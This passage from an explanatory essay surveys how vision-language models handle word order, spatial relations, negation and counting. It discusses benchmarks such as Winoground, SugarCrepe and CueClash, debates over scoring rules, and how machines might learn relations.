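Yuksekgonul and colleagues then ran a much larger test, with more than 50,000 cases, in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022). They concluded that models trained to match images with captions often treat a caption as a bag of words, a list whose order doesn't matter. In one example, the model BLIP chose "the grass is eating the horse" over the correct caption with 81% confidence, a result repeated in Bhattacharya's *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026).

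How these models learn explains much of this. CLIP's training compares each picture's own caption with 32,767 others. If the picture shows a horse eating grass, the other captions might be about boats, birthday cakes and football matches, and hardly any will describe grass eating a horse. The model can therefore find the right caption by detecting a horse and some grass, and learning which one eats the other would barely reduce its loss.

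If this explanation is right, different training should help. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports that changing CLIP's training objective raised its score on the word-order part of Yuksekgonul's test by 21.9 points.

The design of the models also matters. CLIP compares a picture and a caption only after reducing each to a list of numbers. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) attributes the problem to that comparison, because neither its image network nor its text network behaves like a bag of words on its own. Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, cite a proof that lists made only by adding up the parts of a scene can't record which property belongs to which object. This is also why adding the lists for the cup and the ball gave (1, 1) for both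 arrangements.

### Passing without looking at the picture

"The grass is eating the horse" is a poor choice of wrong caption for a test, because anyone can reject it without seeing the picture. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that this fault was widespread in the tests then in use, which showed one picture with several captions. "Blind" models that never received the picture scored higher on them than the best vision-language models. A model could also improve its score by learning which sentences sound odd, and the paper concluded that earlier reports of progress had been greatly exaggerated.

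Their repaired test uses wrong captions that a language model wrote to sound natural, and they filtered the items to remove the biases they could find, though some may remain. Anudeep and Poddar cite *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (2025) as finding that simple rules that never use the picture do about as well as CLIP on most tests with one picture and two captions.

This trick doesn't work on Winoground, because a blind model rates a caption the same whichever picture comes with it. It therefore prefers the same caption both times, and its text score is zero. But many of Winoground's items test more than word order. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) analysed them and, according to *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), found that 19.5% need complex reasoning and 12.5% have unusual wording. A model could understand "in" and "on" perfectly and still fail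 to match the caption "it starts with Z and ends with A" to a picture of a zebra.

The two photographs in a Winoground item also differ in much more than the relation. Delisle and Perona estimate that about 97% of the pixels change between the two. For their own test, they used an image generator to make small edits to 80 scenes, such as turning a red tin blue, and checked all of them by hand. These edits change only 8% of the pixels on average. They tested 22 models that, like CLIP, process picture and caption separately, and the best group score was 13.9%, again below chance.

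Their most useful comparison is between changing one object's colour and swapping the colours of two objects. The 22 models scored between 17.2% and 52.4% on the first edit. On the second, where both captions contained the same colour words, 21 of the 22 scored 5.8% or less. The models could detect a colour but could not keep track of which object had it. Delisle and Perona go further and say the models systematically choose the wrong arrangement. That doesn't follow from the group score, because a model that chose the same caption for both pictures would also score close to zero.

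### Whether the scoring rule hid ability

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argued that the group score is unfair to models that have the right information. They proposed adding up the numbers for each way of matching the two pictures with the two captions, and passing the model if the correct matching has the higher total. In the lightbulb item, the correct matching totals 0.31 + 0.27 = 0.58 and the wrong one 0.29 + 0.26 = 0.55, so the model that failed above now passes. Zhu and colleagues could then train the model briefly on its own matches, which made it pass under the old rule too.

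On Winoground, this raised the score of SigLIP-B16, a later relative of CLIP, from 10.25% to 67%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 69.75% to 91.38%, above the human score of 85.5%.

Much of the rise comes from the rule itself. There are only two ways to match two pictures with two captions, so a guessing model now passes half the time instead of a sixth. One way to allow for this is to ask what fraction of the distance from chance to a perfect score each model covers:

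| Model | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP-B16 | below chance | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 83% |

SigLIP is somewhat more sensitive to word order than the group score revealed, but much less than "67%" suggests. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the human figure was calculated under the old rule. Anyone who passes an item under the old rule also passes it under the new one, so the human score under the new rule would be at least as high.

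The new rule also gives the model information it would not have in ordinary use, namely that each caption belongs to exactly one of the pictures. A robot looking at one table has to decide whether the cup is on the ball without a second table for comparison.

Anudeep and Poddar showed that the scoring rule made CLIP look worse than it was, but that most of its failures were real. CLIP failed the image score on 355 Winoground items. In 213 of these, or 60%, the correct matching already had the higher total, and CLIP failed because one picture scored higher with both captions, as in the lightbulb example. They then removed from each picture's list of numbers whatever it shared with the average of the two captions. This can't change which caption scores higher for a picture, and they proved that it makes the group score equal to the text score. CLIP's group score rose from 9% to 31%. In the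 other 69% of items, the wrong caption scored higher for at least one picture, which no adjustment that preserves the order of the captions can fix.

### Word order since 2022

Newer models read the picture and the words together instead of comparing two finished summaries, and they do far better under the original rule.

| Model | Results reported | Winoground group score |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | | 16.7% |
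| CLIP | 2022 | 8% |
| VinVL | 2022 | 14.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2023 | 36.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | October 2025 | 69.75% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | March 2026 | 62.8% |
| People | 2022 | 85.5% |

Bhattacharya reported the Qwen figure, which rose to 66% when the model first picked out the relations in the caption that seemed relevant to the picture. Bhattacharya gives chance as 6.3%, which would be correct only if the text and image scores were independent. Qwen3-VL is a small model that anyone can download, and GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so neither number is an upper limit for models in late 2026.

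Delisle and Perona tested three commercial models on 200 items using the edited pictures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 42.5%, about three times the score of the best CLIP-like model, but Gemini 2.5 Flash got 12% and Claude Haiku 4.5 got 13%. Some of the errors came from the order of the pictures and had nothing to do with relations. When Gemini had to choose between two pictures, it was right 76.5% of the time if the correct one came first and 30% if it came second, so the researchers asked every question in both orders.

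### Spatial relations, negation and counting in 2026

The most informative recent test, *CueClash* (Dan, November 2026), concerns space. It tests whether machines can tell if statements about computer-drawn scenes of coloured blocks are true. In one scene, the question is whether a pink cube could pass between a purple cylinder and an orange sphere. It would fit easily, because the cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap is 1.85. But the cube is much nearer the camera, so it looks too wide in the image, where it is 132 pixels across and the gap is only 60.

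Dan chose the statements so that a model judging by the flat picture alone would be right exactly half the time, the same as guessing. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored between 76% and 86%, but they were 18 to 37 percentage points more accurate when appearances were right than when they were misleading. On the scenes of medium difficulty, GPT-5.5 scored 96% when appearances were right and 61% when they were misleading. For two of the five relations, the misleading cases were also harder for other reasons. Without those two relations, the difference was 7 to 29 points. The models were set to reason only briefly. When Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 reasoned for longer, the difference on questions about fitting through gaps shrank but did not disappear.

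Dan then gave the same models the positions of the blocks as numbers, along with a definition of each relation, and they got 99% to 100% right. So they can apply "between" and "taller than" almost perfectly when given the positions, but they are bad at working out the positions from the picture. This is nearly the reverse of the robot with perfect detectors for "cup", "ball" and "on", which detected everything but could not combine what it detected. People also misjudge depth, and when Opus 5.5 drew maps of the scenes from above, it corrected for depth about as well as human observers of real scenes do.

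In other tests from late 2026, models also handled rough relations better than exact ones. In *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 92.8% of questions about relative position but only 27.4% of those about distance, and 71.8% overall. Claude 4.6 still made mistakes with simple relations in *SpatialChain* (2026), scoring 76% on "left of" and 83% on "right of", with over 300 examples of each. On questions that require predicting spatial arrangements in *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026), the best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 58%, while people scored 87.2%.

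Negation is hard to learn from captions, since people seldom write down what a photograph doesn't show. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of training captions contain a negation. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) describes earlier work in which vision-language models scored close to chance on descriptions with "no" or "not" and tended to ignore those words.

Large commercial models now do better, though not reliably. An answer that suits "Which of these is red?" will not suit "Which of these is not red?", so a model that understands the "not" should change its answer. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer 73.7% of the time on one set of questions about images and 68.6% on another. GPT-5.6 Luna did so 61.4% and 57.1% of the time. A changed answer may still be wrong. But the three models tested on Dan's statements,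 half of which contained a negation, made almost no mistakes once they had the coordinates. The strongest models seem to have little trouble with "not" in a simple true-or-false statement about a scene they already know.

Machines still count poorly when a picture contains many objects. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 gave the exact number for 74.4% of photographs with 2 to 10 objects and for 72% of pictures of fewer than 60 dots. For photographs with 8 to 80 objects, it was exactly right only 24% of the time and was off by seven on average. Like "on", a number word does not label any single thing in the picture. To count cups, a system has to find every cup and also make sure it counts each one once.

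### From choosing a caption to acting

In all these tests, the system has to judge a scene. To follow an instruction, it also has to find the thing the words describe and act on it. *GUI-Primitives* (August 2026) tests a simple case on computer screens, where the model is given an instruction that identifies a target by its position and has to give a point inside that target. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, scoring 32.4% on the items that people had checked. People chose the right target 96.9% of the time, but their task was slightly different, so the real gap may be smaller than 65 points. In some of its misses, the model may also have understood "below" and identified the right button, but put the point slightly to one side.

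Following an instruction correctly is also not by itself evidence of systematicity, because a robot that has practised "put the cup on the plate" a thousand times may have learned the sentence as a single signal. The test is whether it can follow "put the plate on the cup" without having practised it. The networks that named coloured shapes passed a simpler test on combinations their trainers had held back, but they never had to distinguish two arrangements of the same words.

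It has become very difficult to hold combinations back from models trained on the internet, because nobody can search all the text and video in the training data for every way of saying or showing that a plate is on a cup. A robot that runs on such a model may seem to be combining words in a new way when it is reproducing something similar from that data. One remedy is to use combinations so arbitrary that the data are unlikely to contain them. Dan's scenes come close to this, since few people can have written about whether a pink cube fits between a purple cylinder and an orange sphere. The near-perfect results with coordinates are therefore fairly good evidence that the models apply these relations to new objects, at least in text. A stricter remedy is to train a smaller system from scratch on data the researchers control, which the experiment with withheld pairs of stacked objects would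 need.

### Relations learned from people

Suppose a robot passed all these tests, matching both pictures with their captions, judging the relation correctly despite perspective, and obeying "put the plate on the cup" the first time it heard the command. It would have a relation with two roles that it could fill with any names it knew and check against what it saw, which the robot with three labels lacked. That would refute the claim that networks trained on examples can only produce labels. The results with coordinates already make that claim hard to defend for relations in text.

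Cangelosi's second sub-problem is how an agent can create relations among its symbols without a person making the links for it. A model trained on captions and books did not create "on" or "between". It learned from text in which millions of people had already sorted out who does what to whom and expressed it in word order. The model can describe far more than Steels's agents could, but in this respect it is further from what Cangelosi asked for, because those agents invented their own markers for who pushed whom.

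Cangelosi also asked why nobody had built a robot that learns language as a child does. Children don't invent "on" either, so a machine that learned relations from other people's sentences while looking at what they described would be a fair answer. The remaining differences are that a child needs far less text and can stack the cups herself to see what happens.

Researchers testing whether a machine can create relations would have to leave out the human sentences. They could give two agents cameras and a task in which it matters which object is on top, let them develop their own signals, and then test those signals using Winoground's design. Each agent would see a cup on a ball and a ball on a cup and signal what it saw, and the other would have to tell from the signals which was which. If the agents could also do this for objects they had never described together, and nobody had given them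 the two roles in advance, they would have solved a small version of the second sub-problem.
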